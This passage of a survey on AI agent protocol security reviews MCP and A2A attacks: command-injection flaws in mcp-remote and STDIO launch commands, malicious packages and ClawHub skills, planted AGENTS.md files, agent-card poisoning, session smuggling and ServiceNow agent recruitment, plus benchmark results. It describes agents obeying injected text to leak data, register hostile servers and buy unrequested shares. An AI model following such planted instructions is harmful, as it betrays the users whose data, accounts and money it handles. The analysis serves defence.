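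Isolating servers from one another is a cruder alternative, and Maloyan and Namiot found that it reduced task completion as well as attacks. With no isolation, attacks across servers succeeded 61.3% of the time and the agent completed 94.2% of its ordinary tasks. Asking the user before data passed between servers cut the attack success rate to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. Blocking all such transfers cut attack success to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. Isolation between servers would not have prevented the GitHub or Supabase leaks, because in each the attacker's text came in and the private data went out through the same server.

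## 2025 and 2026: flaws in server software, packages and instruction files

The GitHub and Supabase leaks depended on a model following instructions in a stranger's text, but many other attacks around MCP work even when the model does nothing wrong. MCP clients and servers are ordinary programs that open web addresses, accept connections and start other programs, and their developers have repeated decades-old mistakes. An attacker who exploits one of these mistakes can often run commands on the victim's computer (remote code execution).

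### mcp-remote: a login address that ran as a command

In early 2025 most MCP hosts, including Claude Desktop, could connect only to servers on the user's own machine. Many users got around this with mcp-remote, a small program that the host starts locally and that passes messages to and from a remote server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, that let a hostile remote server run commands on the user's computer. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.)

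When a remote server requires a login, mcp-remote gets the address of the login page from the server and opens it in the user's browser. On Windows, the library that opened the address built a command containing it for PowerShell, the system's command-line program. A hostile server could put its own command inside the address, and PowerShell would run it. MCP's official TypeScript kit processed the address first, but it accepted kinds of address that no login page would use.

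This is the same error as SQL injection and has the same kind of fix. The maintainer of mcp-remote patched it in version 0.1.16. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires clients to accept only web addresses for logins and forbids them to open these through a command shell. The command ran during login, before the model had read anything from the server, so a more cautious model would not have helped.

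JFrog rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10. The attack worked only if the user connected to a hostile server, or connected without encryption on a network where the attacker could alter the traffic. On macOS and Linux, the researchers could start programs but had little control over the inputs. JFrog calls this the first full remote code execution on a client "in a real-world scenario", but its evidence is a demonstration on a widely used tool, with no reported victims.

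### Local programs that websites and neighbours could reach

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. It consists of a browser page and a background program that starts the server being tested. The background program originally required no password and did not check where requests came from. If a developer visited a hostile website while the Inspector was running, the site could use the background program to start any program the attacker chose. Oligo Security reported this flaw, CVE-2025-49596, in 2025, and version 0.14.1 added a session token and a check on the origin of requests.

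Developers often leave such programs unprotected because the programs accept connections only from the same computer. But a browser on that computer runs code from every site the user visits. Oasis Security (2026) found a similar problem in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox let a web page open a WebSocket connection to the user's machine without asking the user. Safari blocked such connections. In the browsers that allowed them, a page could contact OpenClaw's gateway, the local program that controls the agent. The full attack combined three weaknesses, none of which was enough by itself.

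In June 2025 Backslash Security examined about 7,000 publicly available MCP servers and reported that hundreds were set to accept connections on every network interface. One wrong setting can cause this, and it may let anyone on the same office or café network call the server's tools. Backslash counted settings, so its figure does not measure how many of these servers were running on shared networks without a firewall.

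For local servers, the official guidance recommends a connection called STDIO (standard input and output). The client starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's input and output, so there is no network port for a website or another machine to reach. But the client needs a command to start the server, and in 2026 researchers and Anthropic disagreed publicly about who should make sure that command is safe.

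### The dispute over launch commands

The security software company OX Security studied GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add their own STDIO servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the researchers found that any operating system command they entered would run, even when no MCP server started. MCP's official developer kit ran the command after receiving it from the LangChain library that GPT Researcher used to connect to MCP. The researchers had first suspected LangChain.

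OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the application gives the kit the name of a program and its inputs, and the kit runs the program. The kit then returns a connection if the program is a working MCP server, or an error if it isn't, but by then the program has already run. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical flaw at the core of MCP, present in the official kits for every supported language.

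The command runs even when no server starts because STDIO is meant to run local programs, and a kit generally can't tell whether an arbitrary program is an MCP server without starting it. How dangerous this is depends on who chooses the command. Normally the application's developer or the computer's owner chooses it, and they can run commands there anyway, but OX found applications in which someone else could choose it.

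| How the attacker supplies the command | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Types it into a settings form | LangFlow | Access to the site, which gives any visitor a session token |
| Hides it in the inputs of a permitted program | Flowise | Access to a form that allows only certain programs |
| Alters a web request to select STDIO, which the form does not offer | Letta | An account |
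| Gets a coding agent to edit its own list of servers | Windsurf | A prompt injection that the agent follows |

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists more than a dozen affected products. In tests, OX researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms, including that of Letta, whose agents keep long-term memories, and they reported the flaws to the developers. Letta and DocsGPT patched their hosted services, and LiteLLM released a corrected version. Upsonic added a warning instead. The advisory lists every version of LangFlow, IBM's tool for building agents, as affected. OX reported that flaw on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement only on 18 March.

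The attack on Windsurf, an AI code editor, begins when a user copies a harmless-looking prompt into it from the attacker's website. When Windsurf fetches the same site, it receives different text containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them and adds a server to its configuration file without showing the user the change, and the new server's launch command runs at once. OX's summary lists both Cursor and Windsurf as open to "zero-click" attacks, but the FAQ on the same page limits this to Windsurf, where the user still has to copy the attacker's prompt. Cursor, Claude Code and the other coding assistants that OX examined required at least one approval.

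#### Anthropic's answer

OX asked Anthropic to change the kits. Anthropic declined, telling OX that the behaviour was expected and not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX also reports that Anthropic considers STDIO's behaviour a secure default and leaves developers to check the input. "Secure default" is OX's paraphrase, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO.

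Anthropic's point about permission applies to coding assistants, where a person can refuse a change to a configuration file, but not to LangFlow or Letta, where the person entering the command is the attacker and would approve it. The site's operator, whose computer runs the command, never sees a permission request.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a client and its local server may run with equivalent privileges and that the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox", so the SDK does not protect either from the other. That position is reasonable for a hostile server that the user chose to run, but it leaves open what should happen when a third person chooses the command.

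The *Security Best Practices* page comes closer, since it lists a malicious startup command as an attack. If a client lets users install a local server with one click, it MUST show the exact command in full, warn that the command runs code on the user's system, and get explicit approval. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal for the same rule, notes that Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs. As with tool descriptions, showing the full command helps only users who can recognise a dangerous one.

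#### Which level of weakness is it?

Most of the OX cases are implementation flaws. LangFlow, Letta and the others let unauthorised people choose what the computer runs, and each developer can stop this without changing MCP, as LiteLLM did. Windsurf's case also depends on model behaviour, since the agent had to follow the planted text, but the editor could have required approval before the agent changed the file.

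An attack passes Lotfi and colleagues' test only if it still works when everyone follows the rules. The official guidance is to run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. A site that did this would still run the attacker's command, but the command could do little harm to other users' data. OX points out that the attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or route traffic. The main harm, a takeover of the whole system, would probably fail the test.

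OX has a better case under Zheng and Zhang's definition, which includes missing requirements. MCP's consent rule protects the owner of a laptop, but MCP has no equivalent rule for websites whose visitors can add servers. A binding rule against accepting launch commands from visitors to such sites would fill that gap.

OX is also right that the official kits made the mistake easy. Its researchers found the same error in many separate projects, and nothing in the kits warned developers that the field for a server's launch command would run any command. OX suggested, among other changes, a setting that developers would have to turn on before the kits accepted arbitrary commands. This would at least have made the risk visible, though a developer in a hurry could turn it on without thinking. The setting would change the kits and not the protocol, although OX describes it as protocol-level.

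It also suggested a list of allowed commands. Flowise and Upsonic already had lists of allowed programs, but OX got past both because some of the permitted programs accept an option that makes them run something else. To be safe, a list would have to specify each command in full, including its inputs. Users could then add only the servers the developer had chosen in advance, but many of these products exist to let users add their own.

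Anthropic was therefore right that STDIO is meant to launch programs, but its answer left out hosted applications. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 version of MCP moved even more enforcement from the protocol to developers. Shared kits matter more under this arrangement because many developers will keep the default settings.

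#### The figure of 200,000 servers

OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances has much weaker support than its demonstrations. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers found 7,000 servers at public addresses with STDIO active and extrapolated from them. But an application that uses STDIO is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the launch command. The 150 million downloads are an even less reliable measure of exposure, because one developer or automated system can download the same package many times.

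The number of exposed copies of LangFlow depends on whether "exposed" means reachable from the internet or lacking a login. OX found 915 publicly accessible copies through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, a survey of exposed AI software by the security company Intruder, found just over 300, of which 25 had no authentication. The two searches may also have used different dates and methods. Over 90% of the copies Marr found had some form of login, but OX's attack shows that a login gives little protection if the site issues a session token to anyone who requests one.

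### Malicious packages and open registries

The cases so far involved mistakes by honest developers, but in September 2025 Koi Security reported a package whose publisher had deliberately made it malicious. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service that was not involved in the package. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

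This was a real attack on people who had installed the package, and it needed no prompt injection. The model wrote the email the user wanted. If the host asked for approval, the user saw an ordinary message, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. The attack resembles a rug pull, but the change was in the code, so pinning the tool's description would not have caught it. Users who had pinned the package to a clean version would have stayed on it, while anyone whose configuration fetched the latest release would have received the malicious one.

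Registries, which list or host servers for others to install, can spread such packages widely. OX submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP registries and reports that nine accepted it. The test showed weak screening but did not measure how many hostile servers the registries already contained. OX advises users to install only from verified sources such as GitHub's official registry.

Attackers can also target the registry. Smithery both lists MCP servers and runs them for customers. In October 2025 GitGuardian disclosed that a faulty check on file paths had let its researchers read files on the machine that built customers' servers. One file contained an access token with far more permissions than it needed, which could have given an attacker control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and the keys that passed through them. Smithery had fixed the flaw by then, and GitGuardian reported no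 sign that anyone else had exploited it. An attacker could have used the flaw to compromise servers that customers were already using, without persuading anyone to install a new package.

Signing can reveal that someone other than the publisher has altered a package. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the package's own publisher released the malicious version. The Model Context Protocol project has asked its security group to work out how clients can verify the programs they start, including packages with misleading names or no signatures. The group is also considering what should happen when a server's behaviour changes after approval.

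### Skills: instructions that arrive as a package

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. OpenClaw users share skills through a public site called ClawHub. In February 2026, Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign. Many looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and told the user to install a "prerequisite" that was software for stealing passwords.

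Like postmark-mcp, these malicious skills were real attacks. The count covers skills offered, not infected computers, and Koi's figure of 12% applies to one site at one time, when almost anyone could publish there. The skills are a separate problem from the flaw that Oasis Security found in OpenClaw's gateway. An update could fix that flaw but would not stop a malicious skill that a user had chosen to install.

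Skills are harder to screen than ordinary packages because the harmful part can be plain English. A virus scanner may recognise the password stealer once it has been downloaded, but it has much less evidence for flagging a sentence that sends the reader to a website for a missing component, since many honest installation guides contain similar sentences. An agent with permission to run commands may install the "prerequisite" itself. If the agent lacks permission, the user may install it instead.

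### Instruction files in code repositories

Coding agents also read instructions from the projects they work on. AGENTS.md is a text file in which a project's maintainers tell agents how to build and test the code, or which style to follow. Anyone who can change that file can give instructions to the agents of everyone who opens the project. In an October 2026 finding, a planted AGENTS.md file made Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, register a hostile MCP server.

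Registering a server matters because the server can outlast the task. Its tool descriptions can enter the context window in later sessions, when the user may be working on another project, and if the server is local, its launch command runs on the user's machine. The attack on Windsurf similarly used planted text to add a new server. In both cases, prompt injection let the attacker install software, after which the attack no longer depended on the model following injected instructions.

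An instruction file such as AGENTS.md is harder to treat as untrusted than a web page or an email, because the agent is supposed to follow it. Ignoring all its instructions would make the file useless, so a more workable rule would limit what it can authorise. A project has good reason to specify how its tests run, but much less reason to add a server to the user's own configuration. The host can enforce that limit in code by blocking the agent's access to the configuration file, or by asking the user to approve each change and showing the full launch command.

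Users also need to be asked again when a command they approved changes. OX's advisory lists a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, among earlier reports of the same underlying problem. The security company Check Point reported in August 2025 that Cursor asked for approval when a shared project first added an MCP server, but not when someone later changed that server's launch command. A colleague with access to the project could add a harmless command, wait for others to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one. Cursor fixed this by asking again after any change. The attack, a rug pull that changes the launch command, was again a demonstration.

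### What the surveys of servers measured

The known attacks show what is possible, but not how common the underlying weaknesses are. Several groups have tried to count these weaknesses, and their results depend heavily on whether they scanned the internet, read source code or looked at what people download.

Censys, a company that scans the public internet, counted 12,520 MCP services exposed to the internet in April 2026. The count omits servers that run only on laptops or inside company networks, which include most of those that use STDIO. It also includes servers that are meant to be public, such as one that offers a company's documentation to anyone, so it does not show how many services are vulnerable.

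In 2025 Astrix examined the source code of about 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% needed credentials. About 53% relied on fixed keys, which generally remain valid until someone replaces them, while 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. Fixed keys make the other flaws in this section more damaging, because an attacker can use a malicious package or compromised registry to copy a key and then use it elsewhere. The sample is less representative of large companies' private servers, and it gives little-used hobby projects the same weight as popular servers.

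Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI agents to search the code of 19,000 servers from GitHub for vulnerabilities, and its results show why raw counts need care. The first agent, built on Google's Gemini, reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed the obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked a random sample of 2,287 and accepted only 438, or 19%. If that share held for the rest, about 2,900 would remain, about a sixth of the first count, before any person had checked them. The third agent may also have rejected some real flaws, so the true number could be higher than this estimate.

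A 2026 taxonomy of faults in MCP software classifies problems that occurred in actual projects. It helps developers see what goes wrong in practice, including faults that are of no use to attackers. Because it includes those faults, the number of faults in a category does not show how dangerous the category is. A bad setting that often stops a server from starting will fill a project's issue tracker, while a dangerous flaw like the one in mcp-remote may appear there once.

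The possible damage also depends on what the tools can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, from public MCP server repositories. It sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Over those 16 months, the last group, called action tools here, rose from 27% to 65% of use. It includes file editors and email senders. The paper used downloads to estimate use, which has the same drawback as in OX's estimate, and most action tools did medium-stakes work such as editing files. Even so, the trend means that an attacker who takes over a popular server is more likely in 2026 than in late 2024 to be able to change things as well as read them.

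## 2025 and 2026: attacks between agents

An agent gives up more control when it delegates a task through A2A than when it calls a tool, because the remote agent decides how to do the work and doesn't reveal its methods. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the client therefore can't check what a remote agent does with the data and credentials it receives, or how it produced its result.

The client also has to decide how far to trust the reply. According to Unit 42, developers often build agents to trust their collaborators by default. An attacker can exploit this by running a malicious agent or by getting an honest agent to pass on hostile text.

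### Do models obey other agents more readily?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents built on 18 models run a command that would install malware on a test machine. Seventeen models ran the command when a user typed it, 15 when a document contained it in invisible text, and all 18 when a second agent passed it on after reading such a document.

The paper concludes that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents, based on the three models that had refused at least once. Llama 4 refused instructions from the user and in the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused only those in the document. So only Llama 4 refused a user and then obeyed another agent.

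A model counted as vulnerable if any of six prompts, each tried up to three times, succeeded. The result for agents doesn't depend on this lenient rule, because one prompt had a 100% success rate when an agent passed on the command. The best prompt hidden in a document had a 78% success rate.

The experiment also varied more than the sender. When the command came from another agent, it arrived without the pressuring text that surrounded it in the document, and the receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. A model may have refused the command in the document because of the surrounding text, and obeyed it from the agent because obeying was its assigned role. A cleaner test would send one agent the same message each time and change only the stated sender.

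Lupinacci and colleagues then gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections. All three still ran the attacker's command when it came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent. The receiving agent kept only the network address it needed. The attack between agents worked on all three again when they had a file-search tool with an option to run other programs. The capabilities of the receiving agent's tools therefore mattered at least as much as who sent the message.

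### Discovery: a false Agent Card

An A2A exchange begins when the client fetches the remote agent's Agent Card. In the month Google introduced A2A, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described an early version of an attack on this step. The attacker publishes a forged card on a malicious domain, and a client that accepts it sends its tasks and data to the attacker.

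A card can also carry a prompt injection. Its name, description and skills are free text, and the client typically puts them in the model's context window so the model can choose an agent. Cohen's *One Agent to Rule Them All* calls this a backdoor because a stranger's text becomes part of the delegating agent's instructions. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates the attack with a card whose instructions made the host agent send the user's data to an attacker. The technique resembles tool poisoning in MCP and can work before the client delegates anything.

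### Selection: exaggerated skills

An attacker may simply want their agent to be chosen. For LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant set up a host agent and four dummy agents, then asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars. One of the four was a currency converter, and another was a rogue agent whose card described it as good at everything and included an instruction to always pick it. In its reasoning, the host's model identified the converter as the obvious match, but it chose the rogue agent.

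An attacker who receives every task this way can read whatever users send and return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. LevelBlue describes a hypothetical intruder who has taken over one of a company's agents and rewrites its card to attract the rest of the company's traffic.

This was a single demonstration with no reported success rate. The card combined a boast with a direct order, so the demonstration doesn't show which of them worked. The earlier experiments on tool selection are better evidence that boasting alone can work.

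### The result: a false error message

A remote agent's reply enters the client's context window. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies what happens when such a reply contains a false error message. The experiments used three open-source toolkits, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, in which several agents work for one user. All the agents were honest, and the attacker controlled only a file or web page.

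In the simplest version, the user asks to see a file. The file-reading agent opens it and finds what looks like a security error requiring the file to be run as a program before anyone can read it. The agent reports this to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work. The orchestrator treats it as an ordinary obstacle and tells a third agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's code. Triedman and colleagues describe the file-reading agent as a confused deputy because it turns the attacker's request into a report from a trusted agent.

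The researchers ran ten trials of each combination of toolkit, model, input, error message and user request. In the main test, a web page led the agents to download the malicious file. The systems ran the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the setup. Three injection prompts from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time.

At least one of these averages is wrong. The paper gives an average of 58% for an AutoGen setup in which the agents take turns, but the four models' rates range from 60% to 100%. Their simple average is about 77%, so the reported figure may be too low.

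When a user directly asked for malicious code to be run, systems using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the false error appeared on a web page, they ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote some as an example and warned against running it, but another agent ran it.

Triedman and colleagues present this as a new kind of attack, separate from indirect prompt injection, because it changes which agent acts next. It is still an indirect injection in the broader sense of the term, with the injected text phrased as a technical problem. The three older prompts are a weak comparison, since AgentDojo had already shown how much wording matters. The tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, so the rates are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

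The agents in this study belonged to one user and did not communicate through A2A. With A2A, a malicious remote agent could write the false error itself, without planting a file or web page.

### A long exchange: agent session smuggling

A remote A2A agent can pause a task any number of times to ask the client for more information, resuming work after each answer. In October 2025, Unit 42 described how a malicious agent can use these exchanges to slip in its own requests, and named the technique "agent session smuggling".

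Its researchers built a financial assistant, which had access to a user's portfolio, and a malicious research assistant. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the financial assistant delegated the request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking questions before returning the news. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation.

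In a second demonstration, the research assistant sent extra instructions that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. Both times, the user received the news summary they had requested. The other messages appeared on a developer screen, but an ordinary chat window would probably have hidden them.

A malicious agent with its own model has an advantage over someone who plants text in an email, because it can read each answer and adapt its next question. Unit 42 argues that MCP doesn't allow this, because MCP servers usually handle each call separately and don't run AI models. That is true of typical servers, but a hostile one could run a model and tailor its results for as long as the host kept calling it.

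Unit 42 gave no success rates and had not seen the attack outside its laboratory. *ConVerse*, a benchmark by Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, measures the risk more systematically. It places personal assistants in conversations with outside travel, property and insurance agents, and contains 611 attacks on privacy and 253 on security.

Unit 42 does not consider session smuggling a flaw in A2A itself, since any protocol that supports a continuing conversation between agents would allow it. It mainly recommends that ordinary software ask for the user's approval before sensitive actions, through a channel the model can't influence. That would have given the user a chance to stop the share purchase, but it would not have stopped the first leak unless the software also treated answers to the remote agent as sensitive. To protect those answers, Unit 42 suggests comparing each new request with the original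 task and ending the session if the subject drifts. A patient attacker could get around this check by staying close to the subject, since a research assistant has plausible reasons to ask about a client's investments.

### A2ASecBench: six attacks on the official samples

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested attacks across the whole A2A sequence. They built travel, healthcare and finance versions of the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent passes work to three remote agents. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the test of false agent cards also used four other models. After adding NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, the researchers repeated four of the attacks.

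| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | Registers near-copies of a genuine card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Advertises harmless skills and hides others | 100% | Not tested |
| Cycle overflow | Makes agents pass a task around without finishing it | 100% | 66–73% |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks that wait for input and never supplies it | 100% | 85–91% |
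| Agent-side request forgery | Gets a remote agent to fetch data from its own internal network | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document containing code for the user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

In each spoofing test, the model had to pick the one genuine card from a set that also contained ten altered copies, and any other choice counted as a success for the attacker. Random guessing would give the attacker a 91% success rate, so the 82% result means that the models could barely tell the cards apart. It doesn't show that they preferred the false ones. A client facing one false card would probably choose correctly more often.

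Some of the 100% rates follow largely from how success was defined. Script injection counted as a success once the marked document reached the client agent, whether or not a browser then ran the code. Capability cloaking succeeded if the system remained unaware of the hidden skills, and the samples apparently had no means of detecting them. The drop in quality on ordinary tasks is better evidence of harm. With one cloaked agent present, the system's score on travel tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682, and the scores for healthcare and finance fell further.

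Several of the attacks resemble earlier ones. Half-open task flooding is similar to a denial-of-service attack that opens many network connections and never completes them. Cycle overflow has a similar effect to Corba, which keeps agents busy repeating a message. Developers can limit both without changing A2A, by capping the number of waiting tasks per client and stopping a task after a fixed number of handovers. They can also block requests to internal addresses and remove active code before displaying a document. For these four attacks, Li and colleagues' results mostly show that the sample software lacked ordinary safeguards, although they describe the security of such systems as mainly a matter of protocol rules. Hidden skills are harder to counter without attestation.

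The guardrails also could not inspect messages between agents, because Li and colleagues placed them between the user and the application. The guardrails worked best against request forgery, in which the user's own message contains a suspicious internal address.

### Agent Cards in the wild, and a check before first contact

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for A2A agent cards at the standard address on 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones, fewer than one per 100,000 domains. The search could not cover private company networks and may have missed agents on subdomains, but it suggests that few organisations had published A2A agents openly.

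The researchers also drew up a list of ten ways to manipulate a card.

| Aim | Kinds of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Influence the choice of agent | Direct instructions to the client's model; exaggerated or unsupported claims; instructions to an automated security checker |
| Misrepresent skills | False skills; skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together; skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
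| Avoid detection | Look-alike or invisible characters; long irrelevant text around the instruction; misleading web addresses; missing or contradictory fields |

Two people independently labelled the 310 cards and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, with a description stating that it should be the top recommendation whenever a model recommended such tools. This is closer to the "Summarize with AI" marketing that Microsoft found than to data theft. The labels cover only the text of the cards, so an agent with a benign card could still behave badly.

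Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker called SECCARD to examine a card before the client contacts the agent behind it. It first confirms that the card has all the required fields. It then applies fixed rules to find warning signs such as invisible characters, suspicious addresses and skills that don't fit the description. Finally, a separate language model classifies the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that hijacks it can cause a wrong classification but can't make it act.

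The main tests measured only the language model's judgement, not the three stages together. They used 60 benign cards from the internet and ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals.

It did less well on the cards as found, catching 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagging 14 benign cards, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, which would make it impractical for admitting agents automatically. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 23 and flagged only two benign cards. On a third set of 260 cards, written by a language model, the nine judges' detection rates ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5.

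The 97.0% was also measured against attackers who did not adapt. The researchers wrote the altered cards to fit the same ten categories that SECCARD looks for, while a real attacker could revise a card until it passed. They measured only detection and did not test whether the cards SECCARD missed would have fooled a working client.

A check before first contact also can't detect a later rug pull. Repeating the check whenever the card changes would be practical, since GPT-5.5 took about four seconds per card, but it would not reveal a change in the agent's behaviour.

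### ServiceNow: a harmless agent recruits a powerful one

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described an attack between agents in ServiceNow's commercial software, which companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find and call one another. AppOmni's Aaron Costello tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read and change records.

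Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The user filed a ticket instructing the agent that read it to copy the text of another ticket into the same ticket, and to find other agents if it couldn't do this alone. When an administrator set an agent to work on the ticket, the agent recruited a second one, which copied the confidential text. The low-privileged user could then read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user administrator rights and to send data out by email.

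ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello also attributed the problem to settings, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI". The attack works only if the agents' tools run without supervision. Customers can prevent much of the harm by requiring approval for powerful tools or putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

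But ServiceNow chose the defaults, which put agents in the same team if a company published them to the same chat channel and made them discoverable to one another, often without the customer realising. The underlying design fault is that, unless a company configures them otherwise, the agents act with the rights of the person who started the task, even when they are following text that someone else wrote. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the second agent made it worse because it could do something the first could not. Putting agents in separate teams limits the damage but doesn't change whose rights they act with.

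AppOmni's second ServiceNow finding was an implementation flaw. The software used the same built-in secret across the whole platform and required only an email address to link an outside account to a user. With the secret and any user's email address, an attacker could bypass the normal login checks, impersonate that user and run their agents. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists Virtual Agent API versions before 3.15.2 as affected. The attack did not require a model to follow hostile text, and a software update could fix the flaw, whereas each customer had to review its own settings to address the first finding.

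### Other agent protocols

There is much less evidence on protocols related to A2A. Li and colleagues repeated their six attacks on a system that used ANP. The false descriptions succeeded 98% of the time, and the other five attacks succeeded every time. ANP's verifiable identities don't help a client that chooses an agent by reading its description. Three of the attacks also succeeded every time on LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents that has no discovery step, so those weaknesses aren't specific to A2A or ANP.

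*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) reports that ACP, which may not be IBM's protocol of that name, leaked data and failed to protect the integrity of messages when developers did not turn on strict checks. The paper attributes these problems to the protocol's flexibility and proposes combining ACP's integrity checks with the architecture of CORAL, another agent protocol.

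None of the experiments described here tested a protocol for payments between agents. Unit 42's unauthorised share purchase used an ordinary tool, so it doesn't show whether a payment protocol that required separate proof of the user's consent would have blocked the trade.

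## 2024 to 2026: how five versions of MCP handled identity, tokens and sessions

AppOmni's second attack on ServiceNow worked because the software accepted a shared secret and an email address as proof of identity. A remote MCP server also has to establish who is calling it and what they may do. MCP's maintainers have changed the rules for this in every version since the first. Each version is named after its date.

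| Version | Main change to identity or sessions | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authorisation framework | None |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth logins for remote servers | Strangers calling a server's tools |
| 2025-06-18 | Tokens tied to one server | A hostile server using a token elsewhere |
| 2025-11-25 | Client details published at a web address | A hostile program registering under a trusted name |
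| 2026-07-28 | Check on who issued a login code; no sessions | A hostile login service collecting another's codes; theft of session IDs |

### From no rules to OAuth

The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the protocol's origins as a way to connect local tools. A local server mostly deals with the host that started it, but anyone who finds an unprotected server on the internet can call its tools. The researchers found 7,973 live remote servers, and 41% of them exposed tools without authentication. Most of the exposed servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one let any visitor query a company's customer database of over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

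The MCP changelog for 2025-03-26 lists a new authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. Suppose an AI application needs to read a calendar through a remote MCP server. The application, as client, opens an authorisation server's login page in the user's browser. The authorisation server checks who the user is, asks for approval, and sends the browser back to the client's redirect address with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every request to the MCP server. With a safeguard called PKCE, the client also sends a hash of a fresh secret at the start and the secret itself with the code, so an attacker who intercepts only the code can't use it.

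Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the relevant chapter of the March 2025 specification, makes authorisation optional, and so does the July 2026 edition, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A public server with no login therefore still breaks no binding rule. Zhou and colleagues overstate the requirement when they describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers from the March 2025 version on.

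### June 2025: a token for one server, used at another

In June 2025, MCP servers stopped issuing access tokens and handed that job to a separate authorisation server (Parecki, 2025). Each MCP server now publishes a document listing the authorisation server that clients should use. A malicious server can copy that document from a legitimate one.

den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* gives an example. A user looks for an MCP server that manages travel plans and finds a blog post with an address for one. The address looks right, but the last letter of "travel" is a capital I. The impostor has copied the real travel server's document, so the client sends the user to the real authorisation server. The user logs in and approves what appears to be the real travel service. The client receives a valid token and hands it to the impostor, which uses it at the real server to read the user's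 data.

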